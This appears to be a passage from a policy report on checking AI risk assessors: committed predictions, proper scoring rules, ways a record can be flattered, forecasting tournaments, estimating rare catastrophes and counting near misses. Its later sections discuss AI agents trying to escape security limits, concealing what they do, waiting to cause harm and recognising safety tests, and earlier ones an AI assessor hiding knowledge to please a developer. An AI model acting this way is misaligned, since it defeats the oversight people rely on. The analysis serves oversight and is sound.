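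The contract should also specify whether the developer may redact a prediction when it is due to be revealed. If the developer could block only the predictions that made it look bad, the public would again see only a selection. If a prediction has to stay secret for longer, the assessor could show it to a regulator or inspector, who could check it against its hash and announce whether it came true.

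The California official could use the same method straight away by asking the developer to send, along with its summary, a hash of the full assessment, made with a random string that the developer keeps. The developer could refuse, but it would have little reason to, because the hash would take almost no work and disclose nothing. If an agent later caused serious harm, investigators who obtained the full assessment could check whether the developer had rewritten it since calling the risk "very low".

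## Scoring an assessor's record of predictions

A hash can prove that an assessor wrote "10%" a year before an incident, but not that 10% was a good estimate. One outcome can't show whether an estimate was good unless the estimate was 0% or 100%. A relying party can start to tell a good assessor from a bad one if it scores many predictions with a rule that rewards honesty.

### Two rules that reward honesty

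The best-known rule is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. The score for each yes-or-no claim is the squared difference between the probability the assessor gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The assessor's overall score is the average over all the claims, and lower is better. An assessor that gives an incident a 10% chance scores 0.01 if the incident doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does.

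Suppose that the assessor believes the chance is q but reports p. Its expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term on the right depends only on what the assessor believes, so the assessor can't improve it by lying. The first term is zero if the assessor reports exactly what it believes and positive otherwise. For example, an assessor that believes the probability is 20% expects to score 0.160 if it reports 20%, but 0.1825 if it reports 5% to please the developer.

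Some rules that look just as sensible encourage lying. If the penalty were the gap between the forecast and the outcome, rather than the square of that gap, an assessor that believed a risk was 20% would expect a penalty of 0.32 for saying 20% and only 0.20 for saying 0%. It would minimize its expected penalty by reporting every risk below 50% as zero.

The logarithmic score is the main alternative. The penalty is −ln(p) if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't, so the expected penalty is

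−q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

As p rises, the expected penalty changes at a rate of (p − q) / [p(1 − p)]. The rate is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the expected penalty is again lowest when the assessor reports its true belief, q.

The Brier and logarithmic rules treat confident mistakes very differently. If one assessor gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and it happens, their Brier scores are almost the same (0.980 and 0.9998), but their logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 9.2. An assessor that said 0% would get an infinite penalty, which no later forecasts could offset. Such heavy penalties suit risk assessment, where calling a real danger impossible is the worst mistake, but they also mean one disputed outcome can ruin a long record. A commissioner could publish both scores and treat any forecast below 0.01% as 0.01%.

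An assessor that wants the best expected score should report what it believes, but a prize for coming first can reward exaggeration. Suppose that ten assessors all believe an event has a 50% chance, and only the one with the best score wins next year's contract. If nine of them say 50%, the tenth should say 90%. This will probably worsen its average score, but it gives it a 50% chance of winning outright, compared with 10% if it ties with the others. A government should therefore base rewards on scores rather than rankings.

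### Two calibrated assessors

An assessor is calibrated if the events it calls 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. Calibration is good, but a calibrated assessor's predictions may still not be useful.

Suppose that two assessors judge the same 20 claims about a developer, and four come true. The first assessor says 20% every time. Its Brier score is

(4 × 0.8² + 16 × 0.2²) / 20 = 0.160.

The second gives five claims a 60% probability, and three of them come true. It gives the other fifteen a probability of 1 in 15, and one comes true. Its penalties total 1.2 on the five claims and 0.933 on the fifteen, so its score is 2.133 / 20 = 0.107.

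Both assessors are perfectly calibrated, but only the second one's forecasts help the official decide which claims to check first. The official could examine five claims closely and spend less time on the rest.

A formula by the meteorologist Allan Murphy separates these two qualities. Group together all the claims that received the same forecast. Then

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

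- **Calibration error** is the squared gap between each group's forecast and how often its events happened, averaged over all the claims.
- **Resolution** is the squared gap between how often each group's events happened and how often events happened overall, averaged in the same way. It is high when the assessor separates likely events from unlikely ones.
- **Uncertainty** depends only on the events. If a share b of them happened, it is b(1 − b), which here is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.160.

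The first assessor has only one group, so its resolution is zero. For the second, the five claims came true 60% of the time and the fifteen came true 1 time in 15, against 20% overall, so its resolution is

[5 × (0.6 − 0.2)² + 15 × (1/15 − 0.2)²] / 20 = 0.053.

A third assessor picks out the same five claims as the second but exaggerates, giving those claims a 90% probability and the rest 0%.

| | Always 20% | 60% or 1 in 15 | 90% or 0% |
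|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.026 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| Uncertainty | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.107 | 0.133 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.500 | 0.352 | Infinite |

The exaggerating assessor gets a better Brier score than the perfectly calibrated one that always says 20%. This seems right, because a reader who knows the exaggerating assessor's record can correct for the exaggeration by reading "90%" as about 60%. No correction can extract information from a constant 20%. The logarithmic score ranks the exaggerating assessor lower because one of the events that assessor called impossible happened.

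Twenty claims are too few to be confident in any of this. An assessor that picked five claims at random would include at least three of the four true ones about 3% of the time. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for one assessor's result, but if 30 assessors guessed at random, about one would probably do this well.

### Passing a calibration test while knowing nothing

The assessor that always said 20% had to know that about a fifth of such claims come true. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can become calibrated in the long run without this knowledge, whatever the outcomes, by choosing some of its forecasts at random.

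In a simplified version of the method, the forecaster uses only round numbers, such as 0%, 10% and 20%. Before each prediction, it checks its record. If any number has been exactly right so far, it uses that one. Otherwise, it finds two neighbouring numbers where the lower one has been too low and the higher one too high. Such a pair always exists because 0% can't be too high and 100% can't be too low, so the errors must change direction somewhere in between.

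Suppose an assessor has said 30% fifty times and 18 of those events happened, which is three too many. It has also said 40% fifty times and 18 of those happened, which is two too few. It now chooses its next forecast at random, saying 30% with probability 0.4 and 40% with probability 0.6. If the event happens, saying 40% improves its record and saying 30% makes it worse. If the event doesn't happen, the effects are reversed. These probabilities make the expected improvement and damage nearly cancel whether or not the event happens. In the long run this keeps the record roughly calibrated, and a finer scale of forecasts makes the calibration more exact.

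The randomness is essential. Someone who controlled the events and could predict each forecast could ruin the record by making the event happen whenever the forecast was below 50% and preventing it otherwise.

An ignorant forecaster can also pass stricter tests, such as one that checks calibration separately for the predictions it made after an incident. Ehud Lehrer, and later Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra, extended the result to a broader class of such tests, as *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) recounts. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) explains that the weakness affects even more tests, namely those that use only the forecasts actually made and what then happened. It also constructs a test that an ignorant forecaster can't pass in this way, but such a test has to examine what the forecaster would have said in situations that never arose, and no AI assessor could write all of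 that down.

An AI assessor is more likely to hide some of what it knows than to choose its forecasts at random. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) shows that an expert can pass a calibration test with forecasts that are right on average but less informative than the truth. The second assessor above could have said 20% on all 20 claims to avoid embarrassing the developer over the five dangerous ones, and it would still have been perfectly calibrated.

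Good calibration overall can also hide a bias in one field. Suppose an assessor gives a 20% probability to each of ten cybersecurity claims and ten biology claims. If none of the cybersecurity claims and four of the biology claims come true, the assessor is calibrated overall but has underestimated the biological risks by half. Something like this seems to happen in practice. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms, which found that the forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

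### Comparing assessors on the same claims

The Brier score rewards resolution, so it is harder to game than a calibration test. But it has no natural pass mark. A score of 0.107 could be excellent if the claims were hard to predict or poor if they were easy, and nobody can tell which it is from a single assessor's record.

Asking several assessors about the same claims solves much of this problem. Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed a "cross-calibration" test, which groups claims by the combination of forecasts they received and checks each forecaster's calibration within each group. In the example, the first assessor said 20% and the second said 60% on five claims, and three came true. On the other fifteen, the first said 20% and the second said 1 in 15, and one came true. The first assessor passes an ordinary calibration test but is wrong in both groups, while the second is right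 in both.

*A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) summarises proofs about tests that compare forecasters. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass in the long run, whatever the others do. If such a forecaster takes part, an ignorant one can pass only in a set of cases that is small in a technical sense. But if every assessor is ignorant, comparing them won't reveal it.

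Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein proposed a simpler comparison, the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that one assessor's forecasts gave to the actual outcomes divided by the probability that the other's gave. If the 20 claims are independent, the second assessor's forecasts made the results about 19 times as probable as the first assessor's. The ratio is another form of the logarithmic score, because it depends only on the difference between the two assessors' total logarithmic penalties.

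It takes many predictions to tell good forecasters apart. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest between ten professional forecasters from the Metaculus platform and the ten best AI forecasting programs. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, but if the two teams had been equally good, chance alone would have produced a gap at least that big about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was 20 points, far too large to be luck.

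AI forecasters could also give commissioners a cheap baseline for judging an assessor's predictions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, though it is less clear how well they handle other kinds, such as questions about what would happen under some condition. An assessor with access to a developer's private logs should be able to predict more accurately than an AI that has read only public documents. If it can't, its access probably did little to improve those predictions.

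Each assessor should commit to its forecasts before seeing anyone else's, because copying can look like skill. *The copier line* reports that one AI model's forecasts on prediction-market questions almost exactly matched the market prices it had been shown.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The California official hopes that assessors who score well on predictions of small events will also be right about catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, has tested a similar idea.

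The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament it ran from June to October 2022. Some participants were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions. The 169 participants answered 172 questions about the near and distant future, including the chance of human extinction.

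The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared each person's beliefs about risks by 2100 with their accuracy on the 38 questions whose outcomes were already known. The correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate people weren't consistently more or less worried than the others.

This is discouraging but not conclusive. Thirty-eight questions is a small number, and the participants were similarly skilled, with only 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups, which makes a correlation hard to find. More questions will resolve in 2030. For now, a relying party should treat a good short-term record as evidence that an assessor is careful and well informed, but only weak evidence that its estimate of a catastrophe is right.

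Accuracy may not carry over even between ordinary subjects. Superforecasters and experts scored almost the same overall, but experts did better on AI. Across four questions on AI progress, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, while experts gave 24.6%. One of the four was whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters thought had a 2.3% chance. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people with great records on AI's technical progress have done much worse on politics and culture. An assessor's record should therefore cover the kind of risk it is judging.

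Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. According to the institute, the formulas did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts did better than a typical individual by about one standard deviation, but it didn't clearly beat extending the trend. A commissioner that can afford several assessors should look at their median as well as their separate answers.

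### The newest panel results

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces the institute's regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public, which began that year. Three surveys from 2026 show how much of such a panel's work anyone can score.

In April and May, the panel predicted how long a software task on METR's time-horizon test AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. These predictions were easy to check, and they already looked too low before the survey closed, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR had by then published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

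The next survey, in May and June, is closer to the official's problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. If such an event happens, experts gave a one-in-four chance of it coming by 2031. Multiplying the two medians gives roughly a 15% chance by 2031. This figure covers AI anywhere in the world, including errors in infrastructure and military systems, so it doesn't contradict a developer's estimate of a 0.2% annual risk from its own agents.

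The panel also estimated the chance of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert's estimate for 2050 was 5% if AI progress is rapid until 2030 and 1% if it is slow. The newest survey, from June and July, asked about benefits under the same scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a median forecast that American life expectancy in 2100 will be 95 with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress.

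At most one of these scenarios will happen, so at least one forecast in each pair can never be scored. Someone could eventually check whether life expectancy reached 95, but could never check whether rapid AI progress had added ten years to it.

The wording of questions also matters. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that an earlier survey asked what *percentage of panellists* would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid, but the institute reported the average answer, 23%, as a 23% *chance* of rapid progress. Someone who was sure that exactly 23% of panellists would choose "rapid" would also be sure that most would not. The panellists never gave a probability of rapid progress, so scoring the 23% as one would misrepresent their forecasts.

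### Todd's scorecard and its rivals

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and the leaders of AI companies overestimated it only slightly.

Todd, who sits on the institute's panel, also underestimated how fast AI would improve. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The biggest miss was in research mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI wouldn't solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. AI seems to have solved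 one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

Some forecasts did not underestimate the pace of change. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output by now, and Todd's own forecast for AI companies' revenue may turn out too high.

Other scorecards had different results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts for several AI tests in 2025 were mostly close. The median for FrontierMath, for example, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The clear exception was Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks the "loudest" public predictions, found that only one of the five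 predictions it had settled came true. The failures included a prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

Forecasters were too cautious, about right or far too excited, depending on which predictions one counts. Todd's list is the most useful of the three for judging how experts forecast AI's abilities, because it compares several groups and includes Todd's own mistakes. But Todd picked the examples, and many of the misses share one cause. Todd says that it was unclear in early 2025 whether a recent speed-up would last, and that forecasts that assumed something in between were then too low on one test after another.

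### How an assessor can flatter its record

Someone who chooses which predictions to count can reach almost any verdict on an assessor's accuracy, and an assessor presenting its own record has a strong reason to choose predictions that make it look accurate.

Adding **easy questions** is the simplest way to inflate a score. Suppose the assessor that said 20% for every claim adds 80 claims that almost everyone expects to be false, such as "The developer will lose control of all its models next week." It gives each a 1% chance, and none comes true. Its Brier score falls from 0.160 to 0.032, which looks far better than the informative assessor's 0.107. Murphy's formula doesn't correct for this, because separating trivial claims from real ones counts as resolution.

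The commissioner can prevent this by choosing the claims, or at least by scoring only claims for which several assessors gave predictions. It should also compare the assessor's score with that of a simple formula, as the institute did. An assessor that does no better than a formula that always predicts "no change" has shown little skill, even if its score looks good.

**Correlated questions** make a small amount of evidence look large. Suppose ten claims all depend on whether a developer releases its next model by June, which the assessor thinks has a 50% chance. It says 90% on all ten. Half the time it will be right about everything and score 0.01. If the claims were independent, the chance of getting all ten right would be about one in a thousand, so a reader who doesn't notice the connection will mistake one lucky guess for strong evidence of skill. The gamble makes the assessor's expected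 score worse, 0.41 instead of the 0.25 it would get by saying 50%, but if the gamble fails, the assessor can close and start again under another name.

A fair scorer should group claims that share a cause, average the scores within each group, and then average the groups. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) did something similar in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which scores their own scenario of very fast AI progress. They grouped their predictions by category and found that AI had moved at roughly 65% of the pace they had predicted. Counting every prediction separately would have given 75% or 84%, depending on the type of average. They published all of these figures and used the least flattering as their headline. An assessor's contract should fix the scoring method in advance, so that nobody has to trust the assessor to choose fairly.

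**Dropped predictions** can greatly improve a record, even when there are only a few of them. If the assessor that always says 20% quietly removes two of the four claims that came true, its score on the remaining 18 is 0.107, the same as the informative assessor's. If it removes all four, its score is 0.040. Redactions and lapsed conditions can have the same effect.

The numbered list of commitments described earlier makes missing predictions visible. The scorer should also publish how many claims lapsed or stayed secret and, if the developer allows it, what the assessor had said about each one. Some claims lapse for innocent reasons, but if 30% of an assessor's claims lapsed and most of those were on track to score badly, a relying party should largely ignore the average score of the rest.

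A record deserves even less trust if the assessor builds it after the event, for example by running its current method on last year's questions and reporting how well the method would have done. *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on claims that AI matches the best human forecasters when those claims rest on tests like this, because information about the outcomes can leak into the forecasts. Human assessors have the same problem because they already know last year's news, so only predictions made in advance should count towards an assessor's record.

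## Checking estimates of rare catastrophes

An assessor can build a record of scored forecasts about incidents that happen every few months. But the official most wants to know whether the developer's yearly chance of catastrophe is really 0.2%, and catastrophes are too rare for an assessor to build such a record on them. A developer may instead point to all the years in which nothing went wrong.

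### How little a clean record proves

Suppose that every developer has the same chance p of causing a catastrophe each year, and that one year's luck doesn't affect the next. The chance of N developer-years without a catastrophe is then (1 − p)^N. By the usual standard, a clean record supports a rate below p at 95% confidence if a rate of p would produce such a record no more than 5% of the time. The number of years required comes from

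(1 − p)^N = 0.05.

By the rule of three, after N trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/N, at 95% confidence. Showing that a company's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe is no more than 1 in 1,000 would therefore take about 3,000 company-years without one. The six AI companies that signed the White House accord would together need 500 years to build that record. The rule is rough when N is small. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), a paper on when to let AI agents act without approval, gives the exact upper limit after ten clean trials as 25.9%, compared with 30% under the rule.

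Ten developer-years without a catastrophe barely help to show whether the yearly risk per developer is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100. The chance of such a record is 99.0% at the lower risk and 90.4% at the higher one, so it is only 1.09 times as likely at the lower risk. Someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely should now give the lower one a 52% chance.

Even this favors the developer, because it assumes that every year is alike. The agents of 2027 will be more capable than those of 2024, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that findings from current systems may not transfer to more capable ones. Safeguards also change. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out that an operator who wants to stop human review needs to know the failure rate without it, which a clean record under review does not measure.

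### What NASA's managers and engineers believed

The Space Shuttle is a rare case in which people gave very different estimates of the chance of a disaster that could later be compared with what happened. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, by the physicist Richard Feynman for the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, reports that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Feynman noted that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

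NASA lost Challenger on the 25th Shuttle flight. The run of 24 successful flights before it was 1.27 times as likely under the managers' estimate as under the engineers', but the loss was 1,000 times as likely under the engineers' estimate. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two Shuttles in 135 flights. The chance of at least two losses was about one in a million if the managers were right, and 39% if the engineers were.

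The engineers may also have been too optimistic, at least about the early flights. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) use a later NASA reconstruction that puts the risk on the first flight at 1 in 12. They estimate that just before Challenger the true risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have found, mainly because the assessment would have underestimated the causes of the two accidents.

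Hamlin (2011) found in *Shuttle Risk Progression* that the risk of losing a Space Shuttle hardly fell over the first 25 flights. If the risk stayed near 1 in 12 per flight, NASA had only about a one-in-eight chance of completing the first 24 safely. It completed all 24, and those successes gave it little reason to look for the fault that destroyed Challenger on the 25th.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

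Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should take a tiny estimate at face value, even if the reasoning behind it looks sound. An expert who calculates a risk of one in a million has really calculated the risk *if the argument is correct*. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

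Suppose that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the risk would be 1 in 100 if it were. The claimed one in a million becomes

0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011,

or about 11 in a million. Almost all of this comes from the second term. If the expert had claimed one in a billion, the answer would still be about 10 in a million, so a more impressive calculation would have made almost no difference.

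A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is probably too low for most arguments. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals faced the same scrutiny as leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Physicists make serious mistakes too. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. Their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, so the explosion reached 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

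Their best example is the safety case for a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States. Physicists had put the chance that it would destroy the Earth by creating "strange matter" below 2 in a billion per year. Five years after the collider began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in the argument. The Earth's survival was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed, because nobody would be alive to observe the Earth's destruction. The same is true when humanity's survival so far is used as evidence that extinction is unlikely. Their corrected estimate was even lower, below one in a trillion, so the flaw did not change the conclusion that the collider was safe.

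If an estimate of one in a billion is wrong, the true risk could be much higher but only slightly lower, whereas an error in a moderate estimate could just as easily make the true risk lower as higher. The formula also seems to forbid everything, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, so not dropping it seems just as dangerous.

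P(X | not A), the risk if the argument fails, is harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues admit that estimating such figures is very difficult, and the 1 in 100 above is invented. Their formula is still useful because it shows what a developer has to defend. If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, a developer who wants to keep the total risk below one in a million must explain why the risk would be below 1 in 1,000 even if the argument is flawed.

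The official's developer claims the risk is 0.2%, which is large enough that a 1 in 1,000 chance of an error in its argument would hardly change the estimate. But arguments about AI are much less reliable than that, as METR's reviews of Anthropic's evidence show. If the developer's argument has a 20% chance of being wrong, and the risk would be 2% if it were, the official should use 0.56%, nearly three times the developer's figure.

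### A second argument and a second team

A second argument for the same conclusion can reduce the chance of error if it wouldn't fail for the same reasons as the first. The safety report on black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, Europe's particle accelerator, is a good example. It argued that several physical theories imply that any tiny black holes would vanish immediately, and that even if those theories were wrong, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed old stars that astronomers can still see.

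If three independent arguments each have a 1 in 10 chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 1,000. But if all three depend on the same assumption, and it has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that they all fail is at least 5%. Anthropic's four-step case about sabotage is much closer to the second situation, because its tests provide little evidence if the model could recognise them.

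Commissioners can apply the same idea to assessors by hiring two teams and keeping them apart until both have finished. If their estimates differ by a factor of 100, at least one is wrong by a factor of 10 or more, and the official learns this without waiting for a disaster. Feynman collected four estimates of the chance that the Shuttle's main engines would cause a mission to fail:

| Who estimated | Chance of failure |
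|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer | 1 or 2 in 100 |

People with less to lose from bad news gave more alarming estimates, but four estimates are too few to prove a pattern.

When estimates differ this much, the higher one should count heavily even if it is probably wrong. Someone who gave the independent engineer's lower figure only a 10% chance of being right, and otherwise believed management, should still have put the risk at about 1 in 1,000, which is 100 times management's figure. Taking the midpoint on a scale of powers of ten, a common way to settle such disagreements, would have given only about 1 in 3,000.

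Agreement between teams is harder to interpret, because they may have made the same mistake. Two teams that relied on Anthropic's description of its biological-weapons filters would both have missed the contractors' conversations. At least one team should therefore collect some of its own evidence. Ord and colleagues also suggest having a "red team" argue that the risk is real while a "blue team" tries to assess it objectively, with the two teams taking turns to criticise each other.

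### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Forecasters may put little effort into a question if nobody will ever know the answer. To motivate them, *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with good records into two groups that can't communicate, and paying each person according to how close their forecast comes to the other group's median. A forecaster who expects the other group to be skilled and hard-working can best predict its median by trying to work out the real answer.

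They tested this on 1,284 people, who predicted things such as the weather, oil prices and Covid cases a few weeks ahead. They told one group that a prize would go to the people with the best Brier scores, another that it would go to those whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters, and a third that nobody would score their forecasts. The median results were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34, where lower is better, so reciprocal scoring did about as well as ordinary scoring, and both did better than no scoring. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of forecasts, ordinary scoring did slightly better than reciprocal scoring.

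But people could research the answers to these questions, so the experiment can't show that forecasters would find the truth about an AI catastrophe. On that subject, they may know little more than what other people usually say.

A second study, in August 2020, came closer to that problem. Two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters estimated how many American lives various Covid policies would save. The teams' rankings of the policies agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.83. But their predictions of total deaths, which anyone could check later, were far too optimistic. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, but the United States reported almost 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, and the country had reported almost 317,000 by the end of September.

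Karger and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters might also be lazy, collude with a friend in the other group, or copy a bias they expect the others to have. In an anonymous survey, 7 of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though the differences were small on average.

For AI, secret evidence is the biggest difficulty. Suppose an embedded evaluator has seen a confidential incident and now believes the risk is 2%. The other group hasn't seen it and will probably say 0.2%, so the evaluator scores best by saying 0.2% too. Karger and colleagues suggest using large groups, because somebody in them is likely to find any useful fact. This works if the fact is in an obscure article, but not if it is in a document that the developer keeps confidential. A commissioner should use the method only if both groups can see the same evidence. *Improving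 Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends it as a supplement to ordinary scoring, which seems right.

### Predicting the steps before a catastrophe

Ord and colleagues suggest another check: if a theory of a great disaster also predicts smaller and more common ones, compare those predictions with what happens. The developer might explain its 0.2% as three steps:

- a 20% chance each year that an agent makes a serious attempt to get around security
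- a 10% chance that nobody stops the attempt
- a 10% chance that an attempt nobody stops becomes a catastrophe.

One year of results could cast doubt on the first figure. If six similar developers each had a 20% risk of a serious attempt in a given year, the chance of at least four of them seeing one in the same year would be less than 2%. If four did, the estimate would probably be too low. Staged attacks could test the second figure.

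Before Challenger, NASA could have checked its managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 this way, and nobody who had the engine records should have accepted it. A main engine ran for about 500 seconds on a mission, and the engines had run for about 250,000 seconds in all, mostly in tests, with perhaps 16 serious failures. Engineers had fixed many of the causes, and only three of the failures came in the second half of that time. Even so, Feynman thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, a chance of 1 in 500 per engine per mission.

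The method is weakest at the last step, which nobody can safely test. If the chance of that step is 100% rather than 10%, the total risk is 2% rather than the developer's 0.2%, and every checkable prediction would still come true. The steps may also be linked, because an agent clever enough to get past security is probably better at causing harm afterwards. And the breakdown leaves out pathways that the developer hasn't thought of.

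### Counting near misses

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) defines a near miss as an unplanned event that caused no loss but could have done so under different conditions. The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, has studied near misses at power plants since 1979, when it set up its Accident Sequence Precursor Program. For each event, analysts estimate the probability that the remaining safety systems would also have failed, leading to reactor core damage. An event usually counts as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million.

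*Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) shows how the process works. Plants filed 165 event reports in 2024, and analysts examined 24 of them closely. Nine qualified as precursors, and a tenth came from an inspection. In one of the ten, a reactor in Texas lost its outside power supply and shut down, and its emergency generators started as they should. The analysts put the chance of core damage at 4 in a million.

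The programme weighs near misses by risk as well as counting them. It found 74 between 2015 and 2024, and two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk. Without the other 72, the count would have fallen by 97% but the risk by only about 35%.

The weights come from a model of the plant, so they can be wrong if the model leaves something out. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the first full study of reactor risk predicted one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. The world has had three in about 15,000, which is four times that rate. The comparison is rough, because the study covered American reactors and three accidents could be bad luck. But one of the three, at Three Mile Island, became serious mainly because of poor instruments in the control room, which the study had not considered.

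AI assessors have no comparable model. Reactor engineers can list the systems that must fail before a core melts, but nobody can say what else would have had to go wrong for OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face to become a catastrophe, or how likely that was. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) lists as an open question which kinds of AI misbehaviour are warnings of something worse, and how far one can extrapolate from them.

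People can also draw the wrong lesson from a near miss. On Shuttle flights before the Challenger accident, in which a booster rocket joint failed, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed these joints. In one case the erosion was a third of the ring's radius deep, and a test had shown that a ring failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius. Officials concluded that they had "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the rings weren't supposed to erode at all, so the erosion showed that NASA didn't understand them.

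The count itself can mislead because it depends on who is looking. It may rise when a developer improves its monitoring, and fall when agents learn to conceal what they do. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, reviewed 22 incidents and 102 safety evaluations of AI agents, and found that none of the evaluations reported everything needed to estimate how often agents escape their limits. Bouke splits the chance of an escape on each attempt at a task into two parts:

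chance of escape = chance that the agent tries × chance that the environment lets it succeed.

Suppose one developer's agents try to exceed their limits on 1% of tasks, and its security stops 90% of those attempts. Another developer's agents try on 0.1% of tasks, and nothing stops them. Both have an escape rate of 0.1%, but the first developer is in much more danger if its next model learns to get past the security. The official could tell them apart only if both reported blocked attempts as well as successful ones.

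Near misses are least reliable as a guide to risk when the systems that cause them are changing quickly. A clumsy agent may blunder into many restricted systems and do little harm, while a more capable one may make fewer but more dangerous mistakes. Suppose a developer has 40 near misses in one year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, and 10 the next year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance. The count has fallen by three-quarters, but the yearly risk has risen from 0.4% to 1%. An agent that waited for a good opportunity to cause harm might produce no near misses.

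So a rise in near misses should worry the official more than a fall should reassure them. A developer that cites a fall should also report how many tasks its agents did, what share of those tasks the monitors covered, how many attempts security measures blocked, and what stopped each serious one. If it has introduced a more capable model in the meantime, it should start a new count.

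## Testing assessors on cases with known answers

One way to test whether an assessor notices danger is to give it a system with a known flaw and see whether it finds the flaw. This lets a relying party check the assessor without waiting for near misses. Medical laboratories have to take known-answer tests of this kind several times a year.

### Proficiency testing in laboratories

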